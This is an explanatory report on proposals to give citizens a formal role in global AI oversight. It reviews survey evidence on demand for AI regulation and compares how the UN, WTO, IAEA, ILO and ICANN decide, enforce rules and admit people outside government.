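# Global oversight of AI with a role for citizens: proposals beyond the UN and the WTO

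## What citizen-connected oversight of AI means and why it is proposed

Citizen-connected oversight of AI would give ordinary people a formal part in the international bodies that make or check rules for artificial intelligence. Scholars, campaigners and some technologists have proposed it in several forms, from assemblies chosen by lottery to an elected world parliament. Most of the proposals focus on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies build these models, mostly in the United States and China, and the governments of those two countries have the most direct authority over those companies. People in the other 190 or so countries are affected by the models but have no vote over the companies or either government.

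In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an essay from August 2026, the political theorist Hélène Landemore objects to AI companies and "a couple of governments deciding on behalf of everyone else". She cites the new "constitution" that the American developer Anthropic published in January 2026, which sets out how its model Claude should behave. A small internal team wrote it, with input from a handful of outside experts and from Claude itself. She also notes that OpenAI's ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June. She makes the same complaint about people who want to rein in the industry. In July, more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a statement that calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act and mentions society only once, as a beneficiary.

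The vast majority of states also take no direct part in the international discussion, according to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026). *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports that only 6 of 40 countries surveyed for a 2025 index had signed all five of the main international declarations and initiatives on AI safety, though some of the others may have refused to sign rather than been excluded. The European Union also has influence, so "two governments" is not quite right. Okolo and Raji (2026) point out in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that the EU builds few of the leading models yet exports its rules, because countries elsewhere copy them or have to conform to them. Citizens of countries such as Kenya or Peru can therefore be affected by decisions made in the EU as well as by those two governments.

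There are two arguments for changing this, and they support different remedies. The first is about effectiveness. Developers and criminals can move to wherever the rules are weakest, so a regime has to cover the world to work, and states left out of writing the rules have little reason to enforce them. This supports including more governments, but that would not give citizens a role, since the existing international organisations answer to governments and hear from the public mostly through them. The second argument is that some of the open questions are not technical. Engineers and trade ministers have no special authority to decide what AI is for, what it should never do or how fast it should advance (some lab leaders have themselves called for slowing down). Landemore's case rests on this argument. *Architecture Without an Architect?* doubts that "we, the peoples" can handle AI governance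 at all, and philosophers also doubt whether any sample of people can speak for the rest.

### The basic terms

An intergovernmental body is an organisation whose members are states, and representatives of those states make its decisions. In the UN General Assembly, for example, each member state has one vote, cast by a diplomat. Transnational governance is rule-making across borders in which people or organisations other than governments take part. For example, forestry businesses, environmental groups and social organisations share the votes in the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for certified timber.

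A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people chosen by lottery who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations or decisions. The Global Citizens' Assembly recently brought together 100 people for a climate assembly linked to COP30, the UN climate conference in Brazil, and gave them more than 40 hours of learning, according to Davies in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a submission from the campaign group Connected by Data.

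The lottery is called sortition, and organisers usually adjust it so the group resembles the population. If 100 seats were allocated by each country's share of world population, roughly 18 would go to people in India and 4 to people in the United States, nearly the reverse of how influence over frontier AI is now distributed.

Once the members meet, they deliberate, which means they weigh evidence and give one another reasons in a structured discussion before deciding. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes this from adding up the preferences people already hold, as a poll does. For example, during the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, a People's Panel on AI spent four days following the summit's webcasts and fringe events, questioned experts who had taken part, and then wrote recommendations.

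Two more terms describe why people should accept a body's decisions. Input legitimacy is a claim to authority based on how people take part in a decision, while output legitimacy is based on solving the problem well. The distinction goes back to the political scientist Fritz Scharpf. A parliament relies mostly on input legitimacy, and a central bank mostly on output legitimacy. In a 2023 experiment, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, gathered principles for a model from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. In some areas its answers were less biased than those of the standard model, whose principles Anthropic's staff had written. The lower bias supports the experiment's output legitimacy. The experiment also had input legitimacy, but only within the United States, because nobody outside the country took part.

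### Consulted, advising, deciding

"Participation" covers at least three jobs, and a good deal of confusion comes from advertising one and delivering another.

Officials and companies that consult citizens remain free to ignore their views. Consultation can still influence policy. In 2025 the UK's Department for Education commissioned classroom discussions about generative AI that reached more than 1,000 students, and Davies credits them with changes to the government's standards for such tools in schools, though the department had no obligation to act on them. *Lost in Translation* (2025), which compares formal consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia, says in its subtitle that policymakers "are not really listening". *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes a literature full of short exercises that begin after someone else has set the objectives and rarely give the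 public any right to contest or audit the system once it is running.

A stronger form of advisory role requires officials to reply to citizens' recommendations. When the Irish parliament set up a citizens' assembly in 2016, its resolution committed the government to respond in parliament to each recommendation. The government could still reject a recommendation, but it had to do so in public. Advocates of global assemblies call this arrangement a docking point, a fixed place in an official process where officials must receive and consider the results of public deliberation.

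Deciding means that the citizens' answer takes effect, as a jury's verdict does in a criminal trial. In Ireland, the citizens' assembly advised changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and the voters, a far larger group, decided to change it in a 2018 referendum.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes a finer scale, the Democracy Levels Framework, which runs from minimal consultation to substantive collective control. Three roles are enough to show that a body's name does not determine its role, which is the main thing to watch for. A citizens' assembly can have any of the three roles, depending on what its founders have promised to do with the result.

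### Four questions for any proposed body

Proposals for global AI oversight differ widely in scale and ambition, so comparing them mostly means asking the same four questions about each.

- **Who authorises the body?** The mandate might come from a treaty, a parliament, a company's management or, quite often, from the organisers themselves.
- **Who decides?** This asks whose votes settle the matter, as opposed to who gets to speak.
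- **What can it compel?** A body may be able to fine, inspect or forbid, or it may only be able to embarrass. Landemore expects a global constitution for AI to bind roughly as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does: no court enforces it, but governments that flout it pay a price in reputation.
- **Who can correct it?** Bodies make mistakes, and some fall under the influence of the people they oversee. Somebody needs the power to overturn a decision, replace the members or change the mandate.

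Anthropic, for example, gave itself the mandate to write Claude's constitution, and its own team decided the final text. The document shapes the behaviour of a model that tens of millions of people use, but it binds no other developer. Only Anthropic can revise it, unless a government intervenes. A reader may think the document excellent and still be uncomfortable with these arrangements.

### The evidence that people want regulation

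The largest survey on the subject comes from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries, about a thousand in each, between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Seventy percent agreed at least somewhat that regulation of AI, or of a specific application of it, "is needed", 17% disagreed and the rest were unsure. Agreement was highest in Finland, at 86%, and lowest in India, at 48%, the only country below half. The second lowest was the United Arab Emirates, at 57%. In the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, agreement had not changed.

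Half of the respondents had a university education, so the results for poorer countries probably reflect the views of their better-off and better-connected citizens. This may not inflate overall support for regulation, because only 54% of high earners thought regulation necessary, compared with more than 70% of everyone else.

The same survey asked who should regulate AI. International law and regulation drew the most agreement, at 76%, ahead of national government and existing regulators at 69%. This is weaker support for a global body than the 76% suggests, because respondents rated each option separately and could agree with all of them. Many evidently agreed with more than one, since 65% also wanted the industry that develops or uses AI to regulate it. International law even drew more agreement than the statement that regulation was needed. And 83% of respondents knew of no law or policy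 on AI in their own country, so few can have been comparing an international regime with a national one they had seen at work.

In Britain the main evidence is *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. It covered 3,513 UK residents in October and November 2024, drawn from a panel recruited at random, which makes it a better sample than most. Respondents were asked what, if anything, would make them more comfortable with the use of AI, and could pick several answers. The most common was laws and regulation (72%), followed by the ability to appeal against an AI's decision (65%). Two years earlier 62% had picked laws and regulation, but the institutes treat the rise as indicative only, because the two samples differ in make-up. In response to another question, 88% said it was important that the state or an independent regulator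 should be able to withdraw an AI product that threatens the public with serious harm, instead of leaving that to the companies.

Campaigners have overstated the results of these two surveys, which are strong enough when reported accurately. Davies's submission to the UN says the Melbourne survey found a majority for regulation in every one of 42 countries, but the survey covered 47, and India was an exception. The submission also says that 72% of people want legislation, when the British question was about comfort.

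### Why wanting regulation is not wanting a global body

A survey has to make people choose between international and national rules to find out which they prefer. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, did this with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. Each respondent saw pairs of invented regulatory proposals and picked one from each. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or companies did the regulating, and whether the rules were national or international. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each feature affected people's preferences.

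Proposals that put safety first had a 12-point advantage among respondents. The advantage of international over national rules was about a quarter as large and appeared in only five of the seven countries. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference, although those two publics were, with the British, the most strongly in favour of regulating AI. This is a problem for advocates of a global body, because demand for one is weakest in the two countries whose consent it would need most. Advocates can find some hope in military AI, where respondents preferred international rules more strongly than they did for AI in the workplace or in policing.

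A separate problem is that people trust some governments to regulate AI much more than others. Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*, a chapter of a 25-country survey published in October 2025, reports that a median of 55% trust their own country to regulate AI effectively, ranging from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. The next chapter, *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, puts trust in the EU at 53%, the United States at 37% and China at 27%, with only 13% of Americans trusting China. An intergovernmental body in which the United States and China had the most influence would face this distrust from the start. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance* (Li, 2026) also traces people's trust in different actors to geopolitical rivalry, but finds that supporters of international cooperation trust a wide range of actors, including rivals.

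Americans seem unsure who should be in charge of the most capable AI systems. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults conducted in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of having "a responsible entity" oversee these systems at six or higher. Asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" them, more people chose "None of the above" than any other answer. The researchers interpret this as having no opinion, but it could equally mean that respondents trusted none of the candidates. Among people who did choose a candidate, more than half picked either a multinational or a public-private partnership, though a public-private partnership could be entirely American.

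Support for international enforcement looks stronger outside AI. In an Ipsos poll of 22,029 adults in 31 countries, reported in Global Nation's *At its darkest hour, is internationalism back?* (2026), nearly two thirds agreed with a statement that international bodies should be able to enforce solutions to some problems, such as pollution. A year earlier, a little over half agreed. The statement did not mention AI, and people who would let an international body enforce pollution rules might object to one that could switch off a product they use every day.

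The British survey came closest to addressing the citizens' part of the idea. Half of its respondents said they did not feel represented in decisions about AI, while 27% said they did. Yet when asked who should be responsible for making sure AI is used safely, only 30% of people in England picked an oversight committee with citizen involvement, fewer than the 35% who picked international standards bodies. Across the UK, 58% wanted an independent regulator. In Northern Ireland, 48% picked the committee. The institutes suggest that familiarity with citizens' assemblies may be one reason for the higher figure, but only 156 people there took the survey.

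## How the UN, the WTO and the IAEA decide, enforce and hear citizens

Advocates of new bodies for AI usually begin with what the existing ones lack. The three they mention most often are the United Nations, which has a general remit; the World Trade Organization (WTO), which keeps the rules of trade between countries and settles disputes about them; and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. All three are intergovernmental, but they decide in very different ways. The IAEA's governing board can condemn a country by majority vote, while a single objection is enough to stop the WTO from appointing a judge.

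### The United Nations

The United Nations' mandate comes from its Charter, a treaty that governments made with one another in 1945, and only states can join. The Charter opens with "We the peoples", but its preamble ends with "our respective Governments" agreeing to the text and establishing the organisation.

Each of the 193 UN members has one vote in the General Assembly. Important questions, such as the budget or a recommendation on peace and security, need two-thirds of the votes cast, and other questions need a simple majority. On most subjects the Assembly can only make recommendations, which no state has to follow. Article 12 of the UN Charter bars it from making recommendations on a dispute that the Security Council is handling, though the Assembly now interprets that rule loosely.

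The Assembly has firmer powers over the UN itself. It sets the budget and each member's share, and a member two years behind with its payments can lose its vote. The Assembly can also create new bodies without amending the Charter. In 2025 it set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, in a resolution that *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* lists as 79/325. Its recommendations can also gain influence over time. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Landemore's model for a global AI constitution, began as an Assembly resolution.

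The Security Council holds the UN's binding power. It has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten others, whom the Assembly elects for two years. Under Article 25, every UN member agrees to carry out the Council's decisions, and the Council can impose sanctions or authorise military force. A decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any permanent member can veto a non-procedural decision by voting against it.

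In September 2026, for example, the United States proposed a one-year extension of the mandate of the experts who monitor UN sanctions on Iran. Eleven members voted for the proposal and two abstained, but Russia and China vetoed it, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026). A Russian veto had also ended the monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in March 2024.

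Other states can do little to correct the Council. Since 2022 the Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto, and it met over the Iran vote on 1 October. China defended its vote there and the European Union criticised the outcome, but the debate could not override the veto, as Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) explains. Abolishing the veto would require a Charter amendment ratified by all five states that hold it. The International Court of Justice can rule against a state, but if the state ignores the ruling, the winner's remedy is to ask the Security Council for help. Nicaragua tried this in 1986 after winning a case against the United States, and the United States vetoed the resolution.

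Citizens' groups have one formal channel to the UN. Article 71 of the United Nations Charter lets the Economic and Social Council, a body of 54 states, make "suitable arrangements for consultation" with non-governmental organisations (NGOs). NGOs get only consultation, whereas the two preceding articles allow UN agencies and states outside the council to "participate, without vote". Before making arrangements with a national organisation, the council must also consult that organisation's government, even if the organisation criticises it.

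A committee of 19 governments vets NGOs' applications for accreditation. Accredited NGOs can attend meetings and submit written statements, and many can also speak, but none can vote. The Charter has no equivalent arrangement for the General Assembly or the Security Council, although both invite outside speakers when they choose to. NGOs answer to their own members or donors, so even a generous accreditation system would leave out most people.

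### The World Trade Organization

The Marrakesh Agreement of 1994 established the WTO, whose members decide by consensus, meaning that no member present formally objects. If consensus fails, the agreement provides for a vote with one vote per member, but members almost never hold one. Botswana therefore has the same formal power to block a decision as the United States, but a small country that depends on larger ones for its exports finds it hard to hold out alone.

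The rule is also very hard to change, because amending it requires every member's acceptance. Members have been discussing it in reform talks. In *WTO REFORM* (2026), on Trade β Blog, the trade writer Peter Ungphakorn judges that the talks are keeping the discussion alive, "or treading water", until politics allows real movement. Members hope for some kind of outcome at their next ministerial conference, in 2028.

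Dispute settlement is the main exception to consensus, and it made the WTO unusually strong for an international organisation. Brazil's current complaint against the United States, described in the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), illustrates the early steps.

1. **Consultations.** The complaining government must first try to settle the matter by talking, normally for 60 days. Brazil objects to additional US duties of 25% and 12.5% on its goods, and the two governments held talks in September 2026 without success.
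2. **A panel.** On 24 November Brazil asked for a panel of independent experts to hear the case, and the United States refused. A government can generally do this only once, as World Trade Scanner's *Leading Solar and Electronics Producer China Asks for WTO Panel against India* notes of a similar case. If Brazil asks again, the panel goes ahead unless every member, including Brazil, agrees to stop it.
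3. **A report.** The panel decides whether the duties break WTO rules. The members then adopt its report, unless they unanimously reject it or one side appeals.
4. **An appeal.** Three of the seven members of a standing court, the Appellate Body, review the panel's reading of the law. Again only a unanimous membership can reject the result.
5. **Retaliation.** The loser gets a reasonable period to change its policy. If it does not, and the sides cannot agree on compensation, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. An arbitrator limits the retaliation to the value of the harm.

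Trade lawyers call the voting rule in these steps reverse consensus. A decision passes unless every government opposes it, whereas under ordinary consensus a single government can block it. The government that brought the complaint is very unlikely to join the others in opposing it.

The WTO cannot fine a country or strike down its laws, so enforcement depends on whether the winning country's economy is large enough for its trade retaliation to have an effect. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against US restrictions on online gambling, and an arbitrator allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. With around 100,000 people, the country was too small to put much pressure on the United States with tariffs.

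### The empty Appellate Body

Appointments to the Appellate Body still required ordinary consensus, so one member could shut the court down by blocking them. The United States began to block appointments in 2016, under President Obama, and later administrations of both parties continued. By 11 December 2019, too few judges were left to hear an appeal.

Members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can block the ruling indefinitely by appealing to a court that has no judges. By April 2025 governments had done this to 32 panel rulings, according to a WTO count in the Wikipedia article *Appellate Body*, and 11 of those rulings came from complaints against the United States. The United States appealed another ruling this way in February 2026, after losing a case about tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act. Kanth (2026), in *WTO*, a report for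 the campaign group Third World Network, notes that on the same day the United States blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal to fill the court's seats.

The count has since reached 102. At the meeting on 24 November 2026, Colombia presented the proposal on behalf of 132 members, roughly four-fifths of the membership, and the United States again declined. The United States argues that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and it has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Some trade lawyers accept parts of this complaint, and a court that rewrites treaties is a problem for any theory that bases governments' obligations on their consent. Colombia replies that members can discuss reform while the Appellate Body operates and that the treaty obliges them to fill vacancies, but no judge can settle the dispute while the court is closed.

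Governments still bring complaints to the WTO, and panels still rule on them. China and Türkiye have repeatedly postponed the adoption of a panel report on electric vehicles so that they can keep negotiating. A group of members, which does not include the United States, has agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. Members also still ask to retaliate, as Indonesia did this year against the EU, which objected. But according to the European Union's *EU STATEMENTS MADE AT THE REGULAR DISPUTE SETTLEMENT BODY MEETING* (2026), the WTO "no longer guarantees access" to binding resolution of disputes, so Brazil could win its case next year without getting a ruling it can enforce.

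Citizens have even less access to the WTO than to the UN. Only governments can bring a complaint, so a company or trade union has to persuade its own government to take up its case. Outsiders can send written arguments to a panel, which can ignore them, and registered NGOs can attend some sessions of ministerial conferences. For most meetings, the public depends on summaries by WTO staff. Their summary of the November meeting carries a note that it is not a complete account. Trade β Blog's *Why is a top trade publication reporting on a months-old WTO meeting?* (2026) describes the WTO secretariat as under increasing pressure over several matters, including public information.

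### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The IAEA Statute, a treaty from 1956, gives most decisions to a Board of Governors made up of 35 member states. The outgoing Board chooses 13 of them for their advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference, where every member state has one vote, elects the other 22. The Board needs a two-thirds majority to set the budget and a simple majority for most other decisions, and no member has a veto.

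The IAEA's right to inspect comes from each country's consent. Its Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data", but only as needed for checking and only where a state has accepted safeguards, the agency's system of checks. Most states have accepted them because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges every party without nuclear weapons to do so. The treaty does not oblige the five parties it recognises as nuclear powers, which also hold the Security Council vetoes. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports the criticism that this regime ranks states, and that a club of advanced states governing AI would risk doing the same.

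Under a standard safeguards agreement, the state declares all its nuclear material and the design of its facilities, and reports changes. Inspectors compare these declarations with what they measure on site, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. This works well for declared material. But after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary second agreement. A state that accepts it has to declare more, including research and the manufacture of certain equipment, and inspectors can visit undeclared places, usually with 24 hours' notice.

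If inspectors find a breach, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board tells the state to fix the breach and reports it to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The agency's own penalties are mild. The Board can cut off assistance and ask for equipment back, and the General Conference can suspend a member's rights. Penalties that would hurt a determined government have to come from the Security Council.

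A government that disputes the IAEA's reading of its Statute can take the question to the International Court of Justice. It can also leave the agency, as North Korea did in 1994. The Statute gives citizens no role, and the Board meets in private. Some of this secrecy is justified, because few governments would open a nuclear plant to inspectors who published what they saw.

### Iran, from inspection to the Security Council

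Iran accepted safeguards in 1974. In 2002 an exile group revealed an enrichment plant at Natanz that Iran had not declared. In 2006, after a long dispute over undeclared activities, the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council. The Council ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear work and passed a series of sanctions when Iran did not comply (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Russia and China voted for those sanctions.

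In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme and closer inspection, and the Council suspended the sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran then exceeded the limits step by step, and in 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined later that month, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency.

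That September, France, Germany and the United Kingdom brought the UN sanctions back. The negotiators of the 2015 deal had expected that Russia or China might want to protect Iran, so they arranged for the sanctions to return unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A veto of that vote could only help bring the sanctions back. The arrangement uses the same principle as the WTO's reverse consensus, and it worked, although Russia maintains that the move was illegal.

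Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, told the Board that inspectors were back at many of the undamaged sites by November 2025. A new war began in February 2026 with further US and Israeli strikes. In June the Board demanded access and an account of Iran's enriched uranium but did not refer Iran to the Security Council, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). The Arms Control Association dates the finding of non-compliance to June 2026, a year later than The Jerusalem Post does. On 9 September the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council a second time. Russia, China and Niger voted against.

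The Council has taken no new measures against Iran since the referral. Eight days after the referral, Russia and China vetoed the panel of sanctions monitors, so the sanctions remain in force with no panel to monitor them. According to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, Russia argued that the Iranian nuclear question had left the Council's agenda when the resolution behind the 2015 deal expired in October 2025. The Council discussed the referral in October 2026, and Russia disputed the legality of the meeting, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026), a report by Iran's state broadcaster PressTV.

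Before the bombing, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. It has not been able to verify any of that stock since. In the quarter before the Board's November 2026 meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

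Iran gives two reasons for keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites. It says safe access is physically impossible, which Grossi denies. It also says the United States, as a Board member, would learn what the inspectors found and could use it to choose targets. The second reason may be convenient for Iran, but it is harder to dismiss because the United States has already bombed the sites. Grossi told the Board in June 2026 that the conflict was harming the safeguards regime.

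The procedure for referring Iran was the same in 2026 as in 2006, with inspectors reporting and the Board voting, but in 2006 Russia and China were willing to act with the Western powers. Hatz cites a similar reading of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it became possible only once the superpowers saw a mutual interest in limiting the spread of weapons.

### Do governments already represent their citizens?

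Defenders of these organisations answer the criticism that they are undemocratic by pointing out that citizens elect the government that instructs their ambassadors, and can vote it out if they dislike the result. In most democracies, parliament also approved the treaties. On this view, a separate seat for citizens would represent the same people twice, the second time through unelected people. The political scientists Robert Keohane, Stephen Macedo and Andrew Moravcsik add that international rules can improve democracy at home. For instance, a trade treaty makes it harder for one well-connected industry to win a tariff that every shopper pays for.

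American voters have elected presidents of both parties who kept up the blockade of the WTO's Appellate Body, so the blockade is democratic if representation by governments is the standard. But it also overrides the governments of 132 other members, whose citizens cannot vote in American elections. Elections do not make a government accountable to people in other countries who are affected by its decisions, including decisions about frontier AI.

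The reply also assumes that citizens choose their governments. Many do not, including those of China and Russia, which hold two of the five vetoes in the Security Council. Votes in the General Assembly are also not proportional to population. The 129 least populous members could form a two-thirds majority with less than a tenth of the world's population, while India, with more than a sixth, has one vote and no veto in the Council.

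Even where elections are free, many steps separate voters from their country's ambassador. Robert Dahl, a leading theorist of democracy, doubted for this reason that international organisations could ever be democratic. People choose a government for its policies on tax or health, but that government also decides the country's position on uranium. Voters also need to know what their government did in their name, which is easier when the General Assembly records a vote than when governments hold talks at the WTO.

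So calling the three organisations "undemocratic" is too sweeping. A Brazilian or a German has some control over them, though it is weak and indirect, while a Chinese citizen has practically none. A formal role for citizens could help with both problems. It would help much less with enforcement, because the failures over Iran and the Appellate Body came from powerful governments that refused to cooperate.

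| | Mandate | Decision rule | Enforcement | Citizen access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UN** | Charter of 1945, a treaty among states | Assembly: one vote per state, with two-thirds for important questions. Security Council: nine of 15 votes and no veto | Assembly recommends. Council can order sanctions or authorise force if all five permanent members allow it | Accredited NGOs can attend, submit statements and in many cases speak at the Economic and Social Council, without a vote |
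| **WTO** | Marrakesh Agreement of 1994 | Consensus. Reverse consensus in most steps of a dispute | Retaliation by the winning state, but the loser can freeze a ruling by appealing to the empty Appellate Body | Only governments can complain. Outsiders can send arguments that panels may ignore |
| **IAEA** | Statute of 1956, plus a safeguards agreement with each inspected state | Majority of the 35-state Board on most matters, two-thirds on the budget | Inspection, suspension of assistance or membership rights, and referral to the Security Council | No formal role for citizens, and private Board meetings |

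## The ILO, ICANN and the Aarhus Convention: formal roles for people outside government

Some international bodies give people outside government more than the observer's role that NGOs have at the UN. Employers and workers have voted on treaties for more than a century at the International Labour Organization (ILO), now the UN agency for work. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the internet's names and addresses, held one election in which ordinary users chose some of its directors. Under the Aarhus Convention, an environmental treaty whose members are mostly in Europe and Central Asia, any member of the public can bring a complaint against a government.

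### Employers and workers who vote in the ILO

The victors of the First World War founded the ILO in 1919, partly because they feared that badly treated workers would turn to revolution. Each member state sends four delegates to the ILO's yearly conference: two for the government, one for the country's employers and one for its workers. In *International Labor Organization*, the Heritage Foundation, a think tank critical of the agency, describes this structure as unique within the UN system.

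Article 4 of the ILO constitution gives each delegate an individual vote, so a country's workers' delegate can vote against its government. The U.S. State Department's *Chapter I.—Organisation*, which reprints the 1919 treaty, contains the same rule. If a government fills only one of the two non-government seats, that delegate can speak but not vote. This discourages governments from sending an employer and leaving the workers' seat empty.

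A new labour convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast. Governments hold half the votes, so if everyone votes, even unanimous governments need the support of a third of the employer and worker delegates combined. Employers hold a quarter, which is too few to block a convention on their own.

The ILO's newest convention, on gig work, also deals with automated management. The Governing Body, which has the same mix of governments, employers and workers as the conference, put the subject on the agenda in 2023, and delegates negotiated the text in 2025 and 2026. According to *Multi Polarity Underpins the ILC Meeting*, an article in the Indian communist weekly Peoples Democracy, the employers, the United States, the UK, Japan, China and India opposed the plan for a binding convention with a detailed recommendation attached, but the conference went ahead with it.

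Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports that delegates adopted Convention 193 on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. China had changed its position by then and voted in favour, according to the reporter Olivia Le Poidevin. The only governments to vote against were the United States and New Zealand. They had four votes between them, so the other four presumably came from employers.

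The convention requires platform companies to tell workers about automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about their work. If such a system suspends workers or withholds their pay, they can ask for a written explanation and a review with "appropriate human involvement". The online magazine Bot Populi points out several gaps in the text, which does not specify what a company must disclose, tells states to protect commercially sensitive information, and makes no provision for audits. The recommendation would have given more detail, but negotiators ran out of time to finish it. The convention covers only digital labour platforms, as Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* notes, so it does not protect a warehouse worker whose employer uses similar software.

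The convention binds only the states that ratify it. It takes effect in each of them 12 months after ratification, provided that at least two have ratified (The Express Tribune's *World's first gig economy treaty adopted at ILO*). According to the National Law Review, the United States is unlikely to ratify it, although American companies would have to obey the resulting laws in countries that do. The ILO's constitution still obliges every member to put a new convention before its parliament or other competent authority, normally within a year, even if its delegates voted against it.

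### How the ILO supervises governments

Governments must report regularly on how they apply the ILO conventions they have ratified, and must send copies to their country's main employers' and workers' organisations, which can add their own comments. A committee of independent lawyers reviews the reports. Each year a conference committee of governments, employers and workers picks about two dozen of the more serious cases and questions the governments concerned in public. Unions and employers' organisations can also file complaints, but individual workers cannot.

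In the gravest cases the ILO appoints a commission of inquiry. If the government ignores the commission, Article 33 of the ILO's constitution lets the conference call on other members to act, though they don't have to. The ILO first used the article in 2000, against Myanmar over forced labour. In 2023 it used it against Belarus for suppressing independent unions, 18 years after a commission of inquiry made its recommendations, as Scoop's *This Year’s International Labour Conference (ILC) At The ILO* notes. Unions proposed the move against Belarus, and governments and employers overwhelmingly backed it. Belarus still had union leaders in prison in June 2026, according to *ILO Platform Workers Convention 2026 Explained* (2026), an article by the global union federation IndustriALL.

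The same article describes a dispute over whether the official Belarusian delegation was legitimate. The ILO has long been vulnerable to such disputes because governments formally nominate the workers' delegates. Governments must choose these delegates in agreement with the most representative organisations, but that leaves room for disagreement. In 1921 the largest Dutch union federation objected when its government nominated a delegate backed by three smaller federations. The international court at the time sided with the government in 1922 because the three federations together had more members.

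The Dutch unions were independent, but China allows only one trade union federation, led by the Communist Party, so its workers' delegate is hardly a check on its government. The conference can refuse to admit a delegate only by a two-thirds majority, and governments have half the votes. A government can therefore defend a challenged nominee with the support of just over a third of those voting.

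Even free unions speak mainly for their members, and more than half of the world's workers are in informal jobs, where unions are weak. Convention 193, which also covers informal platform workers, is some evidence that unions can look beyond their membership. Consumers and others affected by an industry have no vote.

### ICANN's worldwide election

ICANN, a non-profit company under Californian law, started work in 1998, taking over tasks that the US government had contracted out. Its founders reserved nine of the 19 board seats for the general community of users, known as the At-Large membership, without settling how to fill them. The board first planned for users to elect a council that would choose the directors. After protests at a meeting in Cairo in March 2000, it agreed that users would directly elect five directors, one for each region of the world.

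Anyone with an email address and a postal address could join for free. Applicants registered online, received a code by post and entered it on ICANN's website. ICANN had set a minimum of 5,000 members and built a system for fewer than 10,000 registrations, but more than 158,000 people applied. The servers were overloaded in the last days of registration, but ICANN refused to extend the deadline. About half of the applicants completed the process.

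Voting took place online over ten days in October 2000, with voters ranking the candidates. These are the results that ICANN (2000) announced:

| Region | Members | Votes | Turnout | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 321 | 130 | 40.5% | Nii Quaynor |
| Asia/Australia/Pacific | 38,397 | 17,745 | 46.2% | Masanobu Katoh |
| Europe | 23,519 | 11,309 | 48.1% | Andy Müller-Maguhn |
| Latin America/Caribbean | 3,571 | 1,402 | 39.3% | Ivan Moura Campos |
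| North America | 10,694 | 3,449 | 32.3% | Karl Auerbach |
| **Total** | **76,502** | **34,035** | **44.5%** | |

The 44.5% turnout doesn't count the hundreds of millions of people who could have joined but didn't. One vote in Africa carried as much weight as about 136 in the Asia-Pacific region. The committee that designed the election accepted this so that regions with few internet users would get a director. It expected later worldwide elections for the remaining seats to restore the balance, according to the Carter Center's *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections*, written by an election observer who also sat on the committee.

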